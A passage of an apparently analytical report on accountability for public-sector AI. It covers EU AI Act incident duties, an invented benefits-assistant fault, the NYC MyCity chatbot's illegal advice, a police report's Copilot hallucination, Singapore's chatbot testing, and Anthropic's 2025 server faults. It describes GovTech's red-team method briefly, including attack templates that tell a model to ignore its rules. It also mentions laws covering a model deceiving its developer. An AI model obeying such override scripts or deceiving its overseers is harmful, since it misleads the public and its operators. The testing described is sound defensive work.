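Companies that breach these duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

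### How a city becomes the provider

Suppose the city buys an assistant that only answers general questions, and city staff later add instructions telling it to sort claims. This changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 the city becomes the system provider. The city would also become the provider if it substantially modified a system that was already high-risk.

The city then takes on the duties of a provider as well as a deployer. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints some of the provider duties, which would require the city to put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of compliance, apply the CE mark, register the system, keep its logs and correct any faults. For a benefits system, the city would do the assessment itself, so only its own assurance would support the declaration, much as only GSA's assurance supported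 Login.gov's claim to meet the identity standard.

The integrator stops being the legal provider of that system, but it must cooperate. Under the amendments, this includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the integrator has none of these duties if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious integrator will presumably include that statement in every contract. The city could then take on a provider's duties by editing a few lines of text, without any right to the documents it needs to perform them.

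That result is harsh but defensible, because the integrator never agreed to build a pre-screen. However, the person who edits the instructions may not know that the change has legal consequences. A cloud.gov developer is in a similar position when setting one option on a command brings new security duties.

### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Articles | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, and evaluation and incident duties for systemic-risk models | 53, 55 | In force since August 2025; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
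| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 50 | In force since August 2026 |
| Agreements with suppliers, deployer monitoring and rights assessments | 25, 26, 27 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits |
| Monitoring by the system provider and serious-incident reports | 72, 73 | Not postponed by name, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

The last row needs explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when incident reporting began, and the amendments did not list it among the postponed articles. But they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the article does not yet apply to anything. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives December 2027 as the starting date for benefits and other Annex III uses.

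The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a city can't easily comply with a standard that hasn't been written yet. But public bodies may get much longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only once its design changes significantly or, if it is intended for public authorities, from August 2030. A city that launched its pre-screen this month could run it for more than three and a half years before these duties applied.

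It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change often and that the AI Office is still writing guidelines on when a modification is substantial enough to bring new duties.

### Wrong refusals after a model update

This invented incident shows how the duties would work together once they apply. The city launches the benefits assistant in January 2028. The integrator is the system provider and has registered the assistant as high-risk.

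**6 March 2028.** The model provider releases a new version, and the platform switches to it. The new version scores better in the provider's tests, but it applies the city's rules incorrectly and labels most part-time workers as likely ineligible. The provider updates its documentation but doesn't know the city's rules, so it can't warn anyone about the error. The integrator gets advance notice of the change only if its agreement with the provider requires it, as some US government contracts do.

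From **7 to 26 March**, residents are the first to see the wrong answers, but few know the rules well enough to object, and some give up. The integrator has the conversation logs but doesn't know which answers are wrong. The city's caseworkers would recognise the mistake but see only the claims that people pursue. Traffic on the platform looks normal. No reporting period has started, because each one starts only when somebody becomes aware of a problem.

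On 27 March, a caseworker notices that she has overturned several pre-screens in a row, all for part-time workers. The city now has reason to think the assistant puts people's rights at risk even when staff follow the instructions, so it must inform the integrator and the national regulator without undue delay and suspend the assistant. The city doesn't know that the model has changed or how many people gave up.

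**28 March.** If the city concludes that this is a serious incident, it must tell the integrator immediately, and then the regulator. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the integrator doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the city takes over the integrator's reporting duties and would have to investigate a system whose logs it may not hold.

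The integrator must report to the regulator as soon as it finds that the assistant probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Article 73 also mentions the deployer's awareness, so the safest deadline is 11 April, 15 days after the city noticed the incident on 27 March. The integrator can send an incomplete report first. It can find the affected conversations, but it needs the city to say which claimants were eligible, and only the model provider can explain what changed in the model.

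The deadline could shrink from 15 days to two if the integrator's product was making the same mistake in at least three member states, which the integrator might know but the city wouldn't.

The integrator may not have to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a significant drop in accuracy as a malfunction, and accepts that a wrong credit score can indirectly cause harm when a bank relies on it to refuse a loan. But harm to people's rights is a serious incident only if it involves a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the Commission would require reports only of significant, large-scale interference. Benefit rules are mostly national, but because most part-time workers are women, the refusals might be indirect sex discrimination, which EU law prohibits in some benefit schemes. If they aren't, thousands of people could lose money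 without the integrator having a serious incident to report. The city would still have had to suspend the assistant and warn the regulator on 27 March, because that duty depends on risk.

The Act also requires the integrator, during its investigation, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. The integrator should therefore write to the regulator before restoring the old model version or rewriting the instructions. The city can take the assistant offline at once without destroying evidence. But the rule is addressed to the integrator as system provider, so the model provider could still withdraw the faulty version, and nobody outside that company could then reproduce the error.

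The Act doesn't expressly require the integrator to tell the model provider about the incident. A sensible integrator would do so, if only to get the fault corrected. If it didn't, other cities using the same model through different integrators might not hear about the fault until their own caseworkers noticed it.

The regulator must act within seven days of receiving the report. It supervises the integrator and the city, while the AI Office supervises the model provider, so neither has authority over the whole chain. The amendments simplify this if one company makes both the model and the assistant. That company reports incidents to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the regulator in the company's home country. The city and its residents may be in another country, though the city would still report to its own regulator.

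These reports do not reopen any claims, so the city still has to do that. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but someone who abandoned her claim after a discouraging answer may never have received a decision.

### Reporting by developers alone

California and New York also require incident reports, but only from companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

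| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | System provider, then national regulator | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) |
| AI Act, Article 73 | System provider | National regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55, under the code of practice | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
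| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | New York State | 72 hours |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers extreme incidents, including death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by a developer losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act takes much the same approach, with a shorter reporting period.

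Requiring only the developer to report suits these dangers. The developer may be the only party that can tell that someone has copied its weights or that a model deceived its testers, and when only one company must report, it has little reason to assume that another has. But neither law would require anyone to report the wrong refusals of benefits, which the developer would be unlikely to see and which would not be a catastrophe in the legal sense. California must also let members of the public report critical incidents, so a city official could use that channel, but neither law requires a public deployer to report or entitles it to hear from the developer.

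The AI Act is better designed for ordinary failures because it starts with the deployer, which is closest to the people affected. But it is slower to reach the model provider, which may be the only company able to fix the fault for everyone.

### Information that deployers lack

Critics of the Act often say that it gives deployers duties they can't perform with the information they have. Reed and colleagues explain why some risks stay hidden from the body at the end of the chain. They would keep that body primarily responsible, but would also hold developers and integrators responsible according to what each knows and can prevent.

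Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, apply the criticism to agents. They argue that the Act relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after launch and on clear boundaries between roles. They also argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. In their view, requiring providers to disclose more doesn't solve fragmented responsibility. An assistant that only answers questions is a simpler case than an agent, but a model update can still change its risks after launch.

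Under the Act, deployers don't have to find everything out for themselves, because the model provider must document the model for the integrator, the supplier agreement must cover what the documentation leaves out, and the integrator must give the city instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. A city that received all this would know far more than Login.gov's customers did, and it could refuse to buy a system whose instructions were vague.

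This reply is convincing only for facts that somebody in the chain already knows. If the model provider knows that the model often misreads tables of income limits, that warning can reach the city under these duties, although it passes through the integrator and could get lost there. But before 6 March, no company knew how the new version would treat part-time workers under this city's rules, so no document could have included that information. Wang and colleagues similarly call rules aimed at models in general "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the risks depend on the particular use.

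Someone would have had to run the city's past claims through the new version before residents used it. The Act requires the integrator to test the system, but it doesn't clearly require a new test each time a supplier changes the model. The integrator also needs the city's data to test properly. A city that becomes the legal provider can have a right to technical access for testing, but a city that remains a deployer has no such right under Article 25 and would have to obtain access by contract.

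## Two public-sector failures with generative AI: New York City and West Midlands Police

The AI Act is meant to get deployers more information from their suppliers, but such information would have made little difference in two recent failures. New York City could have discovered that its business chatbot gave illegal advice by asking it questions and checking the answers against the city's rules, as journalists did in 2024. West Midlands Police, an English force, could have caught an AI error in 2025 by looking up whether a football match had taken place.

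### New York's business chatbot

In January 2022 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced MyCity, a website meant to bring all the city's services together. Its chatbot for people who run or want to start a business opened to the public in autumn 2023. It was a pilot, but the city promised "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's Reuters report, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*.

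The city's Office of Technology and Innovation developed the chatbot, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. Nuvalence, a technology company, worked on it with the Department of Small Business Services. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). That was part of the $100 million the technology office spent on MyCity, through about 50 vendors and more than 120 agreements.

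In March 2024 two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their tests of the chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Quartz noted that, according to the city's website, this has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

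The chatbot kept giving wrong answers after the story came out. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. When asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, it said yes and advised telling the customers.

Adams kept the chatbot online. He acknowledged that some answers were wrong but said, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible".

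Adams was right that use by real people reveals faults that developers miss. But the city could have found many of these faults in a trial with volunteers who knew they were testing the chatbot. Instead, it offered the chatbot to business owners as a source of trusted information, and an owner who followed its advice on tips would have broken the law.

Microsoft told reporters that it was helping city staff make the chatbot's answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation", according to Offenhartz. Grounding means making a model base its answers on documents supplied to it. If the city's page on housing vouchers was among those documents, the chatbot had access to the right rule and still gave the wrong answer.

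The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it also expanded the chatbot, which had a record of giving businesses wrong advice, to cover general city services, including cash assistance.

The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project. In January 2026 he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' reports and suggested cutting it. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice saying its "beta test has ended". It had been online for more than two years, and the city had known about its faults for most of that time.

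### Who was supposed to check the legal advice

The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, found no clear answer to this question. The audit describes three divisions of the technology office that oversaw MyCity. One built software, one set data standards and one designed the pages. None of these descriptions includes checking the chatbot's answers against the law. The auditors asked for a list of project managers and their responsibilities but received only generic role descriptions.

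The city had a written rule for testing how fast its public websites loaded. The rule set maximum response times, required tests before launch and specified who had to approve the results. The audit cites no comparable city rule for the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The auditors relied on NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk to criticise the chatbot's inconsistent answers.

The technology office says it tested the chatbot. Its evidence for 2023 was a one-page summary, which the auditors found had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The tests may have been good and the records poor, but journalists found errors about basic rules on wages, tips and housing, so any tests of those subjects were either inadequate or didn't lead anyone to fix the faults.

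The Department of Small Business Services was probably better placed than the technology office to write test questions, because it dealt with businesses. Its commissioner, Kevin Kim, told a panel in March 2024 that the chatbot had "garnered trust". Rakesh Malhotra, Nuvalence's co-founder, said on the same panel that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" and worked through concerns without using them to slow things down. Neither remark shows that the department had agreed to check the answers, or that the technology office expected it to.

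After the reports, Microsoft accepted some role in making the answers accurate, but it didn't say in its statement whether it had agreed to check them before launch. To do so, it would have needed the city's help to decide what counted as a correct answer about New York law.

### Monitoring that made the chatbot look better

The city did monitor the chatbot after the reports. The technology office's weekly reports on the chatbot's accuracy and users' comments identified problems that needed fixing. One weekly report examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23.

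In its reply to the audit, the office said the chatbot was consistently more than 95 per cent accurate. The auditors objected that it had calculated accuracy by dividing by the number of prompts recorded, not the larger number of questions asked. With the number of questions as the denominator, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

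Even the office's own figure is not very reassuring. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, so an error rate of 5 per cent would mean about 110 bad answers. The harm would also depend on which answers were wrong, since a mistake about someone's wages matters much more than one about a park's opening hours.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. Only 70 people rated an answer in those two months, and 50 of them gave it a thumbs-down. The auditors reported this as 71 per cent negative feedback, while the office divided the negative ratings by the total number of answers and got about 2.25 per cent. The office's method counts everyone who didn't respond as satisfied, but the auditors' percentage may exaggerate the problem because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating.

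Neither percentage measures legal accuracy. An employer pleased to hear that he could keep part of his workers' tips might well have given that wrong answer a thumbs-up. Checking accuracy required someone who knew the law to read the answers.

The auditors tested the chatbot themselves and found that small changes in wording could affect its answers. It gave a detailed answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but no useful answer about camps for a "kid 5 year old". When they asked twice about a restaurant's rubbish, it first said it had no information and then answered in detail. The office's reports for August had recorded no inconsistent responses. Officials told the auditors that generative AI may not always be consistent, which is true but is also a reason to ask the same question more than once when testing.

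### An invented match in a police report

Someone at West Midlands Police used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to research a football match. The force had not built or bought an AI service for the task.

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, made up of officials, police and others, advises on the safety of events. On 16 October, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, the group advised that no Maccabi fans should attend. The advice caused a national controversy, and the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

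In its written report for that second meeting, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that a member of the force had traced the claim to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke's team reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews.

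He listed eight inaccuracies in the report. Most of them concerned violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Five of the eight were:

| Claim in the force's report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
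| More than 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had conflated several sources and stated the result as fact |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to Copilot. A month later, in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that oversees policing policy, said it had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It said AI-generated material was already in a letter the force sent to the advisory group's chair on 10 October, six days before the group advised the ban.

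It is hard to tell how much the AI errors contributed to the ban. The invented match appeared in a report written after the original decision, so it can't have influenced the group on 16 October. The force also had genuine reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves. A conversation with Dutch police on 1 October persuaded it to recommend a ban, but the officer who took part had disposed of his handwritten notes. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias led the force to overstate the danger from Maccabi fans, although he found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

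Some of the other errors apparently came from people. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption" about how many were needed over several days. Nobody at the force had confirmed it with the Dutch police. Comparing each claim with its source would have caught both this error and the invented match, so the force did not need a special method for finding AI mistakes.

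### What the chief constable told Parliament

Guildford gave the committee two wrong explanations for the invented match. On 1 December 2025 he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the MPs, "We do not use AI." According to the transcript, the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026), he now said that an officer had found nothing in the national football intelligence system and then searched Google. Asked whether this meant Google's AI function, he said he had been told it was just a Google search. A colleague, Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, added that "AI was not used".

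Guildford corrected this in a letter dated 12 January, which the committee published two days later, according to UK Parliament's *Football Policing* (2025). He wrote that the match had come from Copilot and that he had learned this while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection. He apologised and said that he had honestly believed his earlier evidence.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Others at the force had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January, but nobody had told him. The MPs still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because they had asked him about AI in December, which gave him five weeks to find out.

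This matters for safety as well as for Parliament, because a chief constable who believes his force doesn't use AI has no reason to ask whether anyone is checking the AI's output. The committee's chair told the Commons that the force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Guildford may have taken the lack of authorisation to mean that nobody was using it.

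### Who answered for the police report

Several bodies were involved in the ban, and each could say another was responsible. According to a statement by the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the council took the decision on the advisory group's advice, and the group acted on the force's recommendation. The region's elected police commissioner, Simon Foster, initially told MPs that "accountability and liability" rested with the advisory group and that the ban was not a police decision. But the MP Valerie Vaz, in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, records Mahmood's answer that the chief constable had the final decision on what the force recommended.

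Cooke and the committee also judged the advisory group differently. Cooke thought the force had argued so strongly that members had "little or no option but to accept" its recommendation. The committee thought the group should have challenged the evidence, because the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The chair did ask for a clearer rationale, and later for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force answered the first request with a letter containing false claims and the second with a longer report containing more. Asking for better evidence was sensible, but the group also needed someone to check the force's replies.

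Guildford retired in January 2026, saying that the "political and media frenzy" around his position was harming the force (Jacques, 2026, *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*). In August, the IOPC, the independent police watchdog, was investigating him for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). It has also served notices on a senior officer and a member of staff. The notices mean that the IOPC sees an indication of possible gross misconduct, not that it has found any.

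The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A ban alone seems a weak safeguard, since the force had not authorised the Copilot search. The inspectorate's final report, published in September, goes further, recommending that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment that uses AI, and that the national police college update its guidance.

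### Missing duties and neglected ones

In New York, the missing duty was approving the chatbot's legal answers before launch. The city had people who knew the rules and a technology office that could change or withdraw the service, but the audit does not show that anyone was responsible for making them work together. A row in a responsibility matrix could have helped, for example by making the business department responsible for testing the answers and the technology office accountable for keeping the chatbot offline until it passed. The city would still have needed to decide how many wrong answers it could accept, and on which subjects.

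The technology office was responsible for monitoring the chatbot and did so. But it also ran the project, chose how to calculate accuracy, and used the results to defend the chatbot. An outside auditor with no stake in the project calculated a less favorable figure from the same reports.

West Midlands Police neglected its duty to validate information. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure and had appointed an officer to manage intelligence for this match. Cooke found that some material in the 24 October report had not gone through that structure, and that the intelligence officer had not helped prepare the report. O'Hara told MPs that the force had presented its online research at the first planning meeting, when it still expected to host Maccabi's fans. If that research included the invented match, senior officers had the false information for weeks and did not correct it.

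No one seems to have assessed whether Copilot was suitable for this research, a duty that is easy to miss with a general office tool. A city that commissions a chatbot has an obvious time to ask who will test it, because there is a project, a budget and a launch date, but a police officer can type a question into Copilot without any of these. Microsoft runs Copilot, but it can't know that a particular answer will go into a police risk assessment.

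The force could have applied its existing rule on intelligence to everything in the report, whether the information came from Copilot, Google or a colleague's memory. This would have worked even if the report's author had not told anyone about using AI. It also would not have required assessing every question that staff might ask an AI tool, which the force could not realistically have done.

### Whether a disclaimer moves responsibility

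When the journalists tested New York's chatbot, its page already warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After their report, the city described the chatbot more prominently as a "beta product" and told users to double-check its answers through the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. Later, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

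The chatbot contradicted the warning. When The Markup asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot said yes. The city's promise of trusted information also undermined the warning, since people had little reason to use a business advice service they couldn't rely on.

In practice, the disclaimer left checking to the people least able to do it. Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for New York's restaurants and bars, welcomed the city's attempt but said the chatbot "needs to work". He objected to having to go back to his lawyers after asking it a question, according to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*. A small shop owner may not have a lawyer, and following the links would mean doing the research that the chatbot was supposed to save.

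Calling the chatbot a beta product also suggested that the problem was temporary. Yet officials told the auditors in 2025 that they had no plans to take it out of beta testing. The city could have kept the warning indefinitely without committing to a standard of accuracy.

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar attempt to avoid responsibility in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the bereavement-fare case that CoSAI cites. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

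Air Canada also argued that the customer could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site by following a link in the chatbot's answer. This argument resembles New York's advice to double-check answers through the links provided. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

The ruling is a limited guide to New York because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, does not bind American courts and concerned a company's duty to a paying customer. It also did not decide whether a prominent warning like New York's would have protected the airline. A warning may well reduce what a city has to pay when its chatbot gives a wrong answer, but it doesn't correct the answer, and the city can still test the service or switch it off.

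Kim, the small business commissioner, knew about the Air Canada case before the journalists published their tests. "That can't happen to government," he told the March 2024 panel, explaining that the city could not risk losing people's trust even once.

Warnings can work better between professionals. The inspectorate wants new national guidance by the end of 2026 telling members of safety advisory groups to declare where they have used AI and always have a person verify its output. An official who received a report labelled this way would have colleagues and records to check it with, and a professional duty to do so, unlike a shop owner in New York. If the West Midlands report had carried such a label next to the West Ham match, someone on the advisory group might have looked up the fixture. But the label would have depended on the person who ran the search admitting they had used AI, and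 the force's leaders did not initially learn that anyone had used Copilot.

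## Who can test and who can monitor: Singapore's application tests and a 2025 model fault

New York opened its chatbot to the public with little evidence that its legal answers were right. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), sets out step by step the government's method for testing chatbots before they open. The method is to put questions to the finished application, with its instructions, documents and filters in place, as a member of the public would.

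A test before launch can't find a fault that appears later. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for weeks because of faults in how the company ran them, and Anthropic's own tests missed the problem.

### How GovTech tests a chatbot

The team begins by listing the harms that matter for its service. GovTech adapted general lists of AI risks, tied its definitions to Singapore law where it could, and settled on three groups of harms. The first is undesirable content, which includes hate speech, sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. The second is specialised advice on legal, financial and medical questions, where people might act on unqualified guidance because it came from a government chatbot. The third is political content, which could make the civil service look partisan.

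Testers then write prompts meant to provoke each harm, with one harm per prompt so that a failure reveals a specific weakness. GovTech included prompts in Singlish, the local English with elements of Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil, because models trained mostly on Western text may handle it badly. Harder prompts add a known trick to the same request, such as a script telling the model to ignore its rules.

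Software sends the prompts to the application through a single connection and records the replies. The software treats the application as a black box, so a bad reply counts against the service whether the model, the instructions or a filter caused it.

Judging the replies is the difficult part. Ready-made classifiers can spot open hatred or threats, but not a polite answer to a question the chatbot should have declined. GovTech therefore uses refusals as a stand-in for safety. A program can detect them by searching for phrases like "I cannot", or a second language model can judge the replies, which costs more but handles varied wording better. Goh and colleagues advise checking the model's judgments against those of human markers, since its mistakes directly affect the score.

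The safety score is the share of prompts that received a safe reply. There is no general pass mark, and each organisation has to decide what it can tolerate after reading the unsafe replies. A perfect score doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe, because the prompts cover only some of what people might try. Goh and colleagues say an organisation can still launch a chatbot with a poor score, because other measures, such as requiring users to log in, can reduce attacks. However, a login would not protect a resident who asks an innocent question and gets a wrong answer.

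Counting refusals would be a poor way to test the benefits assistant. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100 per cent, so the paper says that usefulness needs a separate test. GovTech also drops tests that conflict with a chatbot's purpose, so a biology tutor would skip the ones on medical advice. The benefits assistant exists to talk about money and legal rights, so it would have to skip many of the financial and legal tests, even though its most harmful mistakes are in those areas. The city could still use GovTech's procedure, but it would need test questions drawn from claims it had already decided and a judge that knew the right answers.

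### The pilot and the shared tools

GovTech tried the method on two chatbots that were about to open to the public. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn each one into 21 harder prompts, for a total of 33,600. The two chatbots responded quite differently because their set-up and context differed. A language model worked best as the judge, and the same judge could be used for both chatbots.

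The tests found risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before launch. Goh and colleagues report that officials became more confident in the chatbots, but they publish no safety scores, so outsiders can't tell how many prompts got through or how much the fixes helped. The pilot is decent evidence that a government agency can run such tests, but weaker evidence that the tests make a service safe.

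GovTech has since turned the work into services for other agencies. The United Nations Development Programme's *Responsible AI* describes two of them. Litmus tests an application before launch, and Sentinel filters its inputs and outputs afterwards. According to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, agencies can also use approved commercial models with Sentinel built in. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* also mentions a playbook for officials and LionGuard 2, a content filter trained on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil.

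Sharing this service makes sense because a small agency probably can't write 33,600 attack prompts, and the ones GovTech has written work on many chatbots. But GovTech supplies both the filters and the tests that check them, so an agency would benefit from having someone else review the results occasionally. An agency might also wrongly assume that a pass from Litmus covers its own rules, when only its own staff can write the questions that test them.

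Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, also offers voluntary guidance for companies. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

Goh and colleagues end by warning that once application developers test for safety, the companies that train the models may do less of it. They write that application tests should "complement, not replace" the model developers' own. The worry is reasonable, because a provider could point to its customers' tests in a dispute. GovTech's prompts also imitate an average or fairly knowledgeable user, so they would not show whether a model could help an expert build a weapon.

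### What a provider's tests leave out

The reverse is also true, because an application can behave differently from the model inside it. Goh and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in several ways. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. An and colleagues found in 2025 that letting a model retrieve documents can make it less safe. Other researchers found that small changes to the system prompt could do the same.

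In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The models did not change during this time, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

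The three per cent figure from one coding test is weak evidence about benefits advice. But the instruction looked harmless, like the integrator's request for short answers, which could make the benefits assistant leave out the right to appeal. An integrator could use Anthropic's method of removing one line at a time, as long as its tests include the answers that matter to residents.

Neumann and Singh (2026) give a general account of this problem in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Singh also co-wrote the paper on the accountability horizon. They use "cascade" to mean the build-up of effects as one component's output becomes the next one's input. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels the case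 a crisis, and a model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

Tests of the model alone would miss this because they don't include the database and the classifier. A test of the whole chatbot could catch it, but would not show which component to change. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes between components, which requires records from every company in the chain. They accept that publishing some of this information, such as safety instructions, could help attackers.

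Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often such combinations do harm. They are plausibly hard to find, though. Another of the 2026 faults in Claude Code arose where three of Anthropic's own components met. It caused the model to lose the reasons for its earlier steps, and code reviews and automated tests didn't catch it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, although it owned all three components. A city would be looking for a similar fault across four organisations.

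Testing the whole assistant is still the city's best way to learn that something is wrong. The integrator should record which instructions, documents and model version produced each answer, to help trace the cause when a test fails.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

The 2025 faults arose in the software that a provider uses to run its model, not in the applications built on it. This software distributes requests across thousands of chips and picks each word of the answer. It can fail while the model's name and version stay the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping failures of this kind.

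On 5 August, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read much longer texts, and the answers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

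On 25 August Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers using Google's chips, and Thai or Chinese characters began to appear in some English answers. That day it also released new code for choosing words, which triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The bug could exclude the most likely next word from consideration.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
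|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Wrong setting on some chips | Affected three models for between three and eight days | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Compiler bug | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for two other models | Unaffected | Unaffected |

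A public body's exposure to the fault therefore depended heavily on its platform. An integrator using Vertex AI would probably have noticed nothing, while one that bought directly from Anthropic could have had serious problems.

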